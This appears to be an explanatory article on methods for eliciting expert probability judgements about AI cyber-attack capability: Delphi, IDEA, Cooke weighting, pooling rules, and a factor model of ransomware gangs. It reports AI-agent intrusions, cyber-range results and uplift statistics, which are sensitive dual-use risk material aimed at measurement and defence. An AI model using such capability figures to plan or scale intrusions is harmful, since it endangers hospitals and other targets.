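# Eliciting expert judgements about AI capabilities from security, intelligence and military specialists

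## Who the specialists are and what they are asked

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting judgements, usually probabilities, from specialists. Governments and researchers use it where measurements do not exist or would come too late, as with rare accidents at nuclear plants. In recent years they have used it to ask about the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning what an AI system can do under stated conditions. Many of the people who know the most about hacking, espionage and war work outside the companies that build AI. They break into networks, plan operations or judge what foreign intelligence services are doing, and they tell outsiders little about their work.

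Choosing whom to ask and what to ask them is difficult, even before anyone picks a method. The term "security expert" covers people who know very different things, and "how good is AI at hacking?" combines several questions.

### The communities and what they see

Vulnerability researchers look for software flaws that an attacker could use, called vulnerabilities. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is an exploit, and a zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet, usually because the maker does not know about it. For *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) interviewed about thirty people who make exploits, buy them for governments or study the trade. Researchers start by reading a product's code at length, looking for small mistakes. When they find one, they must learn whether it can be exploited, whether the exploit works reliably and on more than one version, and whether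 it would alert the target. A single exploit is rarely enough on a modern corporate system, so researchers link several into a chain.

Penetration testers attack networks with the owner's permission and report what they find. They test whole organisations, including forgotten servers, reused passwords and staff who may or may not be monitoring the network. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how testers must judge which weakness to pursue, when the evidence supports a finding, and where the authorised scope ends.

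Intelligence work divides between operators, who carry out break-ins or run human sources, and analysts, who judge what an adversary can do and intends to do. Operators know the practical difficulties, such as an exploit that stops working after an update or access that is lost for good if a defender notices them once. Analysts and government incident responders see how attackers behave, which no test of a model includes. Swiss authorities, for example, have confirmed their first five cyberattacks with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). The count leaves out attacks that failed early or escaped notice, so it does not establish an 80% success rate.

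Military planners need to know whether a capability will work on a given day, against a given target, and alongside the rest of a campaign. It is risky to base a war plan on a software flaw that the vendor may patch next month, so planners care how long flaws last. RAND, a US research organisation with close ties to the military, found that vulnerabilities in IT infrastructure lasted about three years on average, longer than those in other categories of software.

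Cryptographers study the mathematics that keeps data secret and signatures genuine. They can judge how close a mathematical result comes to breaking a real system. A new and correct attack may still need more computing power than anyone has, or apply only to a scheme that nobody uses.

AI labs have access to models that no outsider has tried, and to versions without the safeguards that make a public model refuse requests. They can study how customers, including a few criminals, use their services. They can also run a test many times on a large computing budget. On simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. A penetration tester who spends an unimpressive afternoon with a public model may accurately report what happened and still underestimate what the model can do. Officials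 have a similar problem. According to Cybersecurity Dive's account of a survey of national security practitioners, a government without its own benchmarks must take capability claims "on faith rather than measurement".

### Narrow and high-trust

A community is narrow if few people have its knowledge. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that thousands of people worldwide can find and exploit zero-days, and that the number who could learn to do it well is in the low hundreds.

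A community is high-trust if members share sensitive knowledge mainly with people whom other members vouch for. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gives the rules for one such community, a pair of mailing lists on which the maintainers of Linux and similar operating systems learn of flaws before the public does. A newcomer must be vouched for by someone already on the private list, or by an unaffiliated person who has been active for years on a related public list. Members may pass on what they learn only to colleagues who need it to prepare a fix, and the secrecy lasts at most 14 days. Other groups do not advertise their existence. Sachs, a conference speaker quoted by OODA Loop, likened them to "fight clubs" in which two or three members vet each entrant and lose their own places if the entrant misbehaves. Even members see only part of the information shared.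 Jisc, which runs the UK's university network, estimates that about 80% of it passes privately or one to one.

High trust and narrow expertise don't always occur together. Fixing a known flaw in Linux is a fairly common skill, so the Openwall lists are high-trust without being especially narrow. In parts of cryptography, researchers publish their proofs openly, though few people can follow them.

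Seniority and fame are poor guides to a security specialist's expertise. DeSombre Bernsen cites a 2024 survey by Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, in which 78% of its hackers were self-taught and 58% were under 25. She reports that most vulnerability researchers leave the trade within a decade, so someone with thirty years in security may never have attacked a modern phone. Some of the most knowledgeable people are deliberately anonymous. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* recounts that Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND based a 2017 study on exploits from a private research group they call only BUSBY.

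*Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, came out of a meeting of about 80 people, including two members of Congress, at the US Capitol in September 2025. A group with this kind of standing can judge what a government should prepare for, but its rank is not evidence that any member could say how hard a particular network is to break into.

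### Four questions about one hospital

The wording of a question changes the answers even of people who know the subject. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said that making a zero-day exploit for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time work, while the median in Ablon and Bogart's data was 22 days. Both may be right, because the 22 days run from the discovery of an exploitable flaw, while the months appear to include the search for it, and targets have become harder to exploit since 2017.

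Questions about AI blur in the same way. Suppose a health ministry asks whether AI can find and exploit a flaw in a hospital's network. It could mean any of these:

| Question | The hospital version | Who is competent to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present capability | Can a model that exists today get from the internet to the patient records by itself? | Testers at labs and government institutes who can run the model, with penetration testers who know what hospital networks look like |
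| Best human performance | How quickly and quietly would the best human team do it? | Leading vulnerability researchers, penetration testers and intelligence operators |
| Uplift | How much more would a given ransomware gang achieve with the model than without it? | Experimenters who compare people with and without the model, with analysts who know the gang |
| Forecast | Will a model do it unaided by the end of 2028? | No single profession: AI researchers know the trend in models, and defenders know how hospitals are likely to change |

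The clearest evidence of what a model can do now comes from running it. Government agencies did this in 2026 with Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). TechInformed reported that it reached step 17 of an attack on a simulated company network on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and supplied the initial access. They did not test it on a live or actively defended network. Someone who has tested hospitals' security would need to judge whether a particular hospital counts as weakly defended.

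Real attacks also provide some evidence. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to exploit a zero-day in MONAI Label, a program for medical images, and gained full control of a university server. This one success shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often the same agents fail.

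A study can compare AI with the best humans only if it recruits them, and most studies recruit whoever is available. Yu and colleagues gave 40 testers, in 20 matched pairs, eight hours to break into a simulated network. One member of each pair could use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the other could not. Each security finding earned 1 to 8 points, depending on its severity. The model working alone scored 76, nearly three times the unaided testers' mean of 26.75 but less than half the best unaided tester's score of 158. The best score with AI help was 135. The experiment does not establish how the strongest AI compares with the best humans. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it seldom refuses security work, and stronger ones exist. The 40 volunteers, who were recruited publicly and paid 1,000 yuan each, probably included few of the world's top few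 hundred testers.

Uplift is the improvement in a person's or group's performance that comes from using an AI system. In the same experiment, testers with the model averaged 65.95 points, about two and a half times the mean without it. A hospital would worry more about the difference in access to the internal network, where an organisation keeps what it most wants to protect. Thirteen of the 20 testers with the model obtained findings on machines there, compared with three of the 20 without it. The model alone never reached that network, so a test of the model by itself would have missed this difference.

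The size of the uplift depends on who the attacker is. Nadya Bliss, a computer security specialist at Arizona State University, told ASU News in *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that a sophisticated attack used to require a sophisticated attacker. If that is changing, novices gain most in what they can attempt, while an intelligence service may gain mainly speed. Ransomware crews fall in between. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who already work much as the testers did, approving the steps of AI workflows aimed at an estimated 62 organisations. Experiments with law-abiding participants may understate what such criminals gain, because criminals are not limited to permitted targets. Fifteen of the 20 testers with the model went outside their permitted targets,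 compared with two of the 20 without it.

Forecasts depend on a rate of progress that keeps changing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, tracks the "time horizon" of AI in cyber tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes with a stated reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models have since far exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Starting from one-hour tasks, two years of growth lead to 8-hour tasks at the slower rate and 34-hour tasks at the faster one. A penetration tester has no special insight into which rate will hold, and a machine-learning researcher may not know whether 34 hours of expert work is enough to take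 over a hospital.

### Capability and consequence

None of the four questions covers what would happen to the patients. In October 2026 the University of New Mexico's hospital in Albuquerque turned ambulances away after a security incident on its computer systems, and more than 30 clinics cancelled appointments, the Associated Press reported in *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). The harm from such an incident depends on backups, paper records and the distance to the next emergency room, as well as on the attacker's skill.

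Capability and consequence can be estimated separately. The chance that a given gang seriously disrupts a hospital within a year is the product of three probabilities: that the gang tries, that it gets in if it tries, and that an intrusion stops emergency care. The last two are conditional, since each assumes that the step before it has happened. With invented values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the result is 0.03, or 3%. If AI doubles the gang's chance of getting in and changes nothing else, the result is 6%. An intelligence analyst can estimate the first probability, a penetration tester the second and the hospital's emergency planners the third. A single expert asked for the overall risk would be combining one informed judgement with two guesses.

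### Why benchmarks do not settle the matter

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Anyone can repeat it, and a model's success on a task can disprove an expert's claim that models can't do it. Many security benchmarks are capture-the-flag contests, in which a player scores by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Larger tests use a cyber range, a simulated network with a planted sequence of vulnerabilities.

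The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could attack well-defended systems. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that models are now too capable for these simpler settings and that tests should include human defenders. Such tests would cost far more, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

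Scores can also mislead. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the model alone made 22 findings, while unaided testers averaged 5.6. Ranking by number of findings would have placed the model near the top, even though it never got past the outer network.

Benchmarks also rely on expert judgement, because someone has to decide what a realistic network contains and which flaws are serious. In a statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits the security firm with helping to design and build its ranges. In the penetration-testing experiment, two experts rated the severity of the 128 distinct findings. They agreed on 115 and needed a third colleague for the rest.

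In the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), Bliss and two co-authors found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities, which they think are advancing faster than the ability to measure them. Participants in the Capitol meeting called existing benchmarks poorly suited to judging strategic risk and preferred to ask whether a system crosses thresholds such as working on its own over long periods. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) combines benchmark results with a literature review and a survey of experts.

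### Putting a number on a judgement

A usable question names the AI system, the target, the amount of human help, the deadline and the evidence that would decide the answer. "Will AI hack hospitals?" is too vague for experts to give a useful probability, because people could not later agree on who was right. An expert's probability expresses a degree of belief, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). When several experts answer, researchers often report the median (the middle answer) and the spread, and they may use a structured protocol to gather and combine the probabilities.

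Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated analyst gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An expert who gives an attack a 0.8 probability of success scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Both measures require observable outcomes, and in this field the people who observe them are often not allowed to disclose them.

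## Methods for turning expert judgement into probabilities

The usual way to get one opinion from a group of experts is to have them meet and argue until they agree. In the early 1950s, researchers at RAND tried keeping the experts apart instead, and many later procedures borrow from their method.

### Delphi

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes how RAND used a series of questionnaires to get estimates from seven experts on a question for which no data existed. Each expert took the viewpoint of a Soviet planner choosing industrial targets, and estimated how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs would cut US munitions output to a quarter of its level. The experts each knew a different part of the problem. Four were economists, and the others were a specialist in physical vulnerability (how much damage a target can take), a systems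 analyst and an electronics engineer.

The panel went through five rounds, about a week apart. *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* (Mukherjee, 2017) reports that the estimates narrowed from a range of 50 to 5,000 bombs in the first round to 167 to 360 in the last, while the median rose from 200 to 276. The original report stayed secret for ten years. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the Air Force, which had the long-range bombers, welcomed the report, and the Navy rejected it.

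In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the answers and then revise their own. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) explains that the committee member who talks most tends to determine the group's opinion, although psychologists had found no significant link between a person's influence on a group and their competence in the problem. Irrelevant talk also buries useful information, and members feel pressure to compromise.

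In a typical Delphi study, the facilitator tells the experts the median and interquartile range (the middle half) of their answers. Experts whose next answer is well outside that range must justify it. The facilitator shares the justification anonymously, and the other experts can reply with counter-arguments. The final median is the group's answer, whether or not the experts agree on it.

Convergence alone is weak evidence that the answer is right, and nobody could check the figure of 276 bombs. In one RAND test with 20 almanac-style factual questions, 23 people saw a summary of the first round before answering again, while 11 others answered again without feedback or a reminder of their first answers. Dalkey reports that the groups converged by similar amounts on all but two questions and were about equally accurate. Much of the narrowing therefore came from people reconsidering their answers.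 Feedback also had some effect, since the second interquartile range fell inside the first on all 20 questions with feedback, compared with only 13 without it.

Intelligence agencies adopted Delphi early. The CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971) used it to judge a rival's intentions, where an outsider might wait decades to learn who was right. RAND, which had invented Delphi, published Sackman's critique, *Delphi Assessment*, in 1974. Sackman argued that people should stop using Delphi until experiments had established its principles and methods scientifically. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, partly agree. They acknowledge that researchers had tested so many simplified versions, often on students, that a harsh reader could say the studies had not all tested the same technique. Rowe and Wright prefer to use the differences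 between versions as evidence about which features matter.

### The IDEA protocol

Two experts may disagree only because they read the question differently, and a summary of their numbers won't show this. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer privately, as in Delphi, but talk to each other before answering privately again. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps, mainly for ecologists.

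Each expert first studies the same briefing, does some research and answers alone. The facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion of why the answers differ, what evidence the experts relied on and how they interpreted the question. Afterwards each expert gives a second answer in private, and the facilitator combines these mathematically, so the experts don't have to persuade each other.

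The protocol also changes the question itself. Suppose the quantity is a rate: of every 100 attempts by a certain kind of ransomware gang, using a certain AI model, against hospitals of a certain kind, how many reach the patient records? The facilitator asks for four things, in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the figure could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
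3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true figure lies between your lowest and your highest?

Asking for the extremes first makes the expert think about reasons for a low figure and a high one before settling on a best guess. People who start from a best guess tend to add a little on each side, which makes their ranges too narrow. The fourth step lets experts choose a range that feels natural and then say how confident they are in it, which most people find easier than giving a range they are exactly 90% sure of. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) found in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* that adding this step made scientists less overconfident.

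Because experts choose different confidence levels, the facilitator has to put their ranges on a common scale. Take an expert whose best guess is 30%, whose range is 15 to 50%, and whose confidence in the range is 60%. To stretch the range to 90% confidence, the facilitator multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5:

- lower end: 30 − (30 − 15) × 1.5 = 7.5%
- upper end: 30 + (50 − 30) × 1.5 = 60%

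This rule is used for convenience. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, with each side scaled separately, the right multiplier would be about 1.95 and the range would run from roughly 1 to 69%. The rule can also produce impossible values. For example, with a best guess of 10%, a range of 2 to 30% and a confidence of 50%, the stretched range starts at −4.4%, and the facilitator has to cut it off at zero. If an expert states 60% confidence but their ranges contain the true value only 40% of the time, the stretched range will still be too narrow.

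A range makes sense for a rate, which somebody could in principle measure. It makes less sense for a one-off event, such as whether a named hospital will lose its records by the end of 2028, because neither outcome can show that the probability was between 15 and 50%. For such questions, the 2018 guide drops the fourth step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which followed IDEA to study cyber risk, collects a best guess and a confidence interval for each part of an attack, then combines the parts by simulation.

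### Cooke's classical model

The basic form of IDEA gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), instead weights experts by their measured performance.

Alongside the questions of interest, each expert answers seed questions, whose answers the researcher knows or will soon know. For example, a penetration-testing firm might ask in how many of its last 50 hospital tests the team reached patient records. For every question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The 5th percentile is the number that the expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert has in effect assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

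An expert's weight is the product of two scores:

weight = C × I

C is the calibration score. Let N be the number of seed questions, *pᵢ* the probability assigned to interval *i* (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and *sᵢ* the share of true answers that fell in it. Then

C = P( χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*) )

The sum measures how far the observed shares lie from the stated ones, and is zero if they match. The expression χ²₃ stands for a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard yardstick for how large such a mismatch tends to be by luck. C is therefore roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. With 10 seed questions a perfect match is impossible, since no one can have half an answer below the 5th percentile. These are some possible results:

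| True answers in each interval, from lowest to highest | Sum | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.044 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.105 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.311 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.751 | 0.002 |

The expert in the last row claimed that 90% of the answers would fall between the outer percentiles, and only 4 of 10 did.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the second score, I, is higher for narrower ones. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers all the experts' answers and calculates the share *rᵢ* of that range that falls in each of the expert's four intervals. The information score for the question is Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*), and I is the average over the questions. If the background range is 0 to 100, an expert who gives 20, 30 and 40 as the three percentiles scores 1.16, and one who gives 10, 40 and 80 scores 0.13.

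Calibration still has the largest effect on the weights. If the expert with narrow ranges has a calibration score of 0.002 and the expert with wide ranges has a score of 0.83, their weights are about 0.002 and 0.11, so the expert with wide ranges gets 98% of the total weight. Analysts often also give no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

The table also shows that an expert's weight falls to an eighth when two of the ten true answers land just outside the expert's range instead of inside it (2, 3, 3, 2 instead of 1, 4, 4, 1). Ten questions are enough to identify an expert whose ranges are far too narrow, but too few to rank two fairly good experts.

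### Pooling the answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of an attack succeeding at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60%, and the researcher weights them equally. The mean is 19.4% and the median is 10%. A third option is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% is odds of 0.25. Multiplying the five experts' odds and taking the fifth root gives odds of 0.135, which is a probability of about 11.9%.

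The same attack is thus nearly twice as likely under one rule as under another, before anyone has changed their mind. Changing a single answer shows how each rule behaves:

| Answers (%) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10, 20, 60 | 19.4 | 10 | 11.9 |
| 2, 5, 10, 20, 95 | 26.4 | 10 | 18.3 |
| 0.01, 5, 10, 20, 60 | 19.0 | 10 | 4.5 |

The mean is the right choice if one of the five is correct and nobody knows which, and it suits decisions that depend on expected harm, such as how much insurance to buy. When probabilities are low, the mean mostly reflects the highest answer. In the first row, the expert who said 60% contributes 12 of the 19.4 percentage points. The mean can also be a probability that no expert believes. If half a panel says 2% and the other half says 60%, the mean is 31%.

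Delphi studies have favoured the median because a careless or eccentric answer has little effect on it. This is a drawback when the eccentric answer is right. If the expert who said 60% is the only one who has watched attackers use the model, the median discards what may be the panel's best information, since it would be the same if that expert had said 11%.

A move from 1% to 0.1% is a large change in belief, and it cuts the odds about tenfold. The geometric mean of odds therefore gives weight to confident answers, whether near 0% or near 100%, which makes it fragile when that confidence is misplaced. In the bottom row, one expert's answer of 0.01% lowers the result from 11.9% to 4.5%. An answer of exactly zero would lower it to zero regardless of the other four answers.

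Averaging experts' probabilities does not account for evidence that only some of them hold. If two analysts start from even odds and each sees a different, independent clue, each might arrive at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who saw both clues would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94%, but any average of the two estimates is still 80%. Some forecasters therefore move the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1, but this makes the estimate worse if the experts rely on the same evidence or make correlated errors.

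Pooling estimates is harder when a risk has several steps, because the result depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the steps are multiplied together. If one expert gives two successive steps a 50% chance each and another gives them 10% each, their overall figures are 25% and 1%, with a mean of 13%. Averaging each step first gives 30% for both, and so 9% overall. This second method combines one expert's view of the first step with the other's view of the second, which loses the fact that the same person was pessimistic about both. Multiplying each expert's own estimates before averaging avoids this, but it requires every expert to answer for every step, including steps outside their field.

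### Whether discussion and weighting help

Dalkey expected structured discussion to produce more accurate answers than questionnaires. He thought people would share more information face to face than on forms, and that a strict format could limit the bad effects of meetings. He split ten graduate students into two groups of five and had each group answer ten factual questions by questionnaire and ten by structured discussion, with a discussion leader chosen at random for each question. The questionnaire answers were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Dalkey remarked that the median of anonymous guesses made before the discussion would have been more accurate than the consensus the discussion produced.

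RAND followed that small experiment with larger ones. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, drew on 14 groups of students who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the group's estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

Later comparisons mostly agree. Rowe and Wright count five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary groups, one in which they were less accurate and one tie. They also count 16 comparisons with "statistical groups", whose members never interact and whose answers the researcher averages. Delphi was more accurate in 12 of these and less accurate in two, with two ties. Leaving out ties, if the methods were equally good, Delphi would come out ahead by luck in five or more of six comparisons about 11% of the time, and in 12 or more of 14 less than 1% of the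 time. The case against ordinary meetings rests on few comparisons, though the psychology of dominant members supports it.

The information panellists share between rounds seems to matter more than whether they talk. Rowe and Wright gave some panels only the average of the answers, some only the members' reasons and some nothing. The panels that saw reasons improved most. Their members changed their answers less often than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. Members who saw averages moved more but did not generally become more accurate, as one would expect if they were conforming. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend collecting reasons from every panellist, including those near the middle, who may have reached the same number for different reasons.

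IDEA's defenders can cite this result. The discussion is for exchanging reasons, and the second answer is private, so an expert can appear to agree with a senior colleague and still give a different estimate. Direct evidence on the estimate-talk-estimate sequence is mixed. Among the studies that Rowe and Wright cite, two found it more accurate than Delphi, three found no notable difference and one found Delphi better. Privacy is also hard to guarantee among specialists who know one another well, because a panellist may recognise a colleague's argument without seeing a name.

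Expertise affects whether the rounds help. In an experiment by Jolson and Rossow, described by Rowe and Wright, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on questions from outside it. Further rounds might therefore improve a panel of penetration testers' estimate of how hard a network is to enter but worsen their estimate of how fast AI will progress. Broader forecasting research suggests that experts are better at judging current conditions than at predicting change.

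The evidence on performance weighting comes mainly from people who use the classical model. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same seed questions were used to set the weights and test the result, but that test is easy to pass. In a harder test, which set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and scored the pooled answer on the rest, performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of calibration and information. They did somewhat worse than equal weights on calibration alone, and their advantage came from narrower ranges. A reader who mainly fears overconfidence could choose equal weights based on the same results.

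Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, had earlier left out one seed question at a time in a smaller set of studies and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this procedure biases the result against performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight when predicting the answer to that question.

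A more practical objection is that good seed questions are scarce, because they must resemble the real questions and the experts must not already know the answers. In hacking and espionage, the closest cases are often secret. An insider may recall an answer that an outsider has to estimate, so the score measures access to secret information rather than skill at estimating. Older cases are easier to find but test knowledge of software no longer in use. Advocates answer that researchers can use questions that resolve within weeks, such as what a model will score on a benchmark whose results are not yet published. These work well for judgements about models but less well for those about a foreign service's intentions.

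Rowe and Wright recommend weighting experts equally. Experts' ratings of their own knowledge seem a poor basis for weights, because Dalkey found no significant correlation between participants' self-ratings and their accuracy on questions with known answers. The more confident members did slightly but consistently better as a subgroup, though not by enough to justify ignoring the others. With ten seed questions or fewer, the most defensible use of a calibration score is probably to exclude the most overconfident experts and weight the rest equally.

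### Cost, speed and AI panellists

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. For questions about AI, the delay may matter more than the cost, because at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated, the length of cyber task that models can complete grows by 55 to 80% during the study. Smaller panels help a little. Rowe and Wright suggest 5 to 20 experts from different specialities and about three rounds, since panellists drop out after each round and the busiest may leave first.

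Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models. Each panellist was the same model instructed to act as a different specialist, and another instance summarised the answers between rounds. To test accuracy, they asked what were in effect seed questions. For each, they hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed a panel of five the other agents' results, and asked for a single round of estimates. The panels, built on two leading models of 2025, missed the true rate by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' mean.

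The panellists were less good at estimating their own uncertainty. Their stated ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than all those the panel had seen, which is the situation anyone judging a new model faces. Five copies of one model also share the same training, so giving them different job titles does not provide five sources of knowledge.

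### Interviews

Many studies of security specialists use no protocol. A researcher talks to people, follows up on what sounds important and writes down the conclusions. DeSombre Bernsen's account of the exploit trade came from such conversations. It explains how the work is done, which a probability could not do.

An interviewer can discover that the question is wrong. A tester asked "Could an AI agent get into this hospital?" may answer that it depends on whether the help desk resets passwords over the phone. If a questionnaire never mentions the help desk, the tester has to guess, and the percentage they give won't show what they assumed. Lorenz and Fritz found a similar problem in a ransomware study, where their AI panels consistently disagreed with human experts on one quantity. They used the written reasons to trace the disagreement to an ambiguity in the question, and the estimates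 became consistent after they reworded it.

Interviews are a poor way to get numbers that can be compared or checked. Each person answers slightly different questions in a different order, often after the interviewer has mentioned what others said. One specialist may say "quite likely" to express the same probability that another calls 40%. The interviewer decides which remarks to quote, and a fluent storyteller is likely to get more space than a hesitant one. When someone turns out to be wrong, it can be hard to establish who predicted what.

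Classical Delphi began with an open round in which panellists named the issues they thought important, and the facilitator built the questionnaire from their replies. Rowe and Wright note that experimenters almost always skip this round to save effort. For a subject as unfamiliar as an intelligence service's use of AI, a few interviews before the panel meets can serve the same purpose, provided the researcher doesn't count the interviewees' opinions again as independent support for the panel's result. Dalkey saw a similar benefit in the bombing study, where the experts' explanations gave RAND the outline of a model that its staff later worked out in detail.

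## What cyber specialists estimate AI adds to attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports nine security experts' estimates of how AI changes the work of one kind of ransomware gang. The researchers divided the risk into factors, collected an estimate for each and multiplied them, rather than asking the experts how much damage the gangs would do in total. The procedure comes from the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, who are largely the same group at SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management.

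### Nine scenarios

The group began by listing kinds of attacker, target and attack. These gave 560 combinations, which they cut to nine with advice from four security experts. They kept attacks that were common in the past, seemed realistic and left room for AI to help.

| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Invoice fraud by phishing |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion; sale of stolen access |
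| Criminal syndicate of about ten | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| Leading state-level institution | Sabotage of a mid-sized electricity company; sabotage of a very large one |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against an arms manufacturer |

Each scenario has the same formula:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

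The researchers first filled it in for a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They drew this baseline from industry reports, police figures and past cases, and one security expert reviewed each scenario.

The human panel worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. The gangs break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal data, encrypt what is left and demand payment.

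### Where ten gangs come from

To estimate how many gangs do this, Murray and colleagues started with "affiliates", the groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger operator. They then narrowed the number:

1. There are about 700 affiliates, assuming 150 at each of the three largest operators and 50 at each of five others.
2. About 200 of them are ten-person groups.
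3. About 40% of those groups, or 80, attack firms of this size.
4. About 40% of the 80, or 32, both steal and encrypt data.
5. About 29% of the 32, or roughly 10, get in through software flaws.

Some of these steps are based on little evidence. The figure of 700 is an extrapolation from one operator that had 193 affiliates at its peak. For the fourth step, sources reported data theft in anywhere from 30% to 96% of ransomware cases. The researchers chose 40% because it was the most directly usable figure. Using 80% would have given about 19 gangs.

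They put the 90% range at 1 to 40 gangs. The low end assumes that several of the shares are low at once, and the high end assumes that all of them are high, which would be unlikely if the errors were independent. On the other hand, the range treats the 700 as certain.

The other factors took similar work. Three ways of estimating a gang's attempts per year gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers settled on 200. Success requires nine uncertain technical steps, with baseline probabilities from 50 to 90%, which multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The baseline is therefore

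10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

To check whether this was plausible, the researchers calculated that ransom payments worldwide would total about $600 million a year if every affiliate earned as much per person as these gangs. A blockchain analysis firm counted $813 million in 2024. This suggests the estimate is the right order of magnitude, but the comparison would not reveal errors that cancel out, such as overestimating the number of gangs and underestimating the number of attempts.

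Reviewers can also accept an existing estimate too readily. To test this, the group sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and used planted errors.

### Turning a benchmark score into a number of gangs

The experts then estimated how each factor would change with AI. To keep the answers useful when new models came out, the researchers described the AI by the hardest benchmark task it could solve. A typical question is: if this is the hardest task the AI can do reliably, and the gang has full access to the AI, how many gangs will there be? "Reliably" means more than nine times out of ten.

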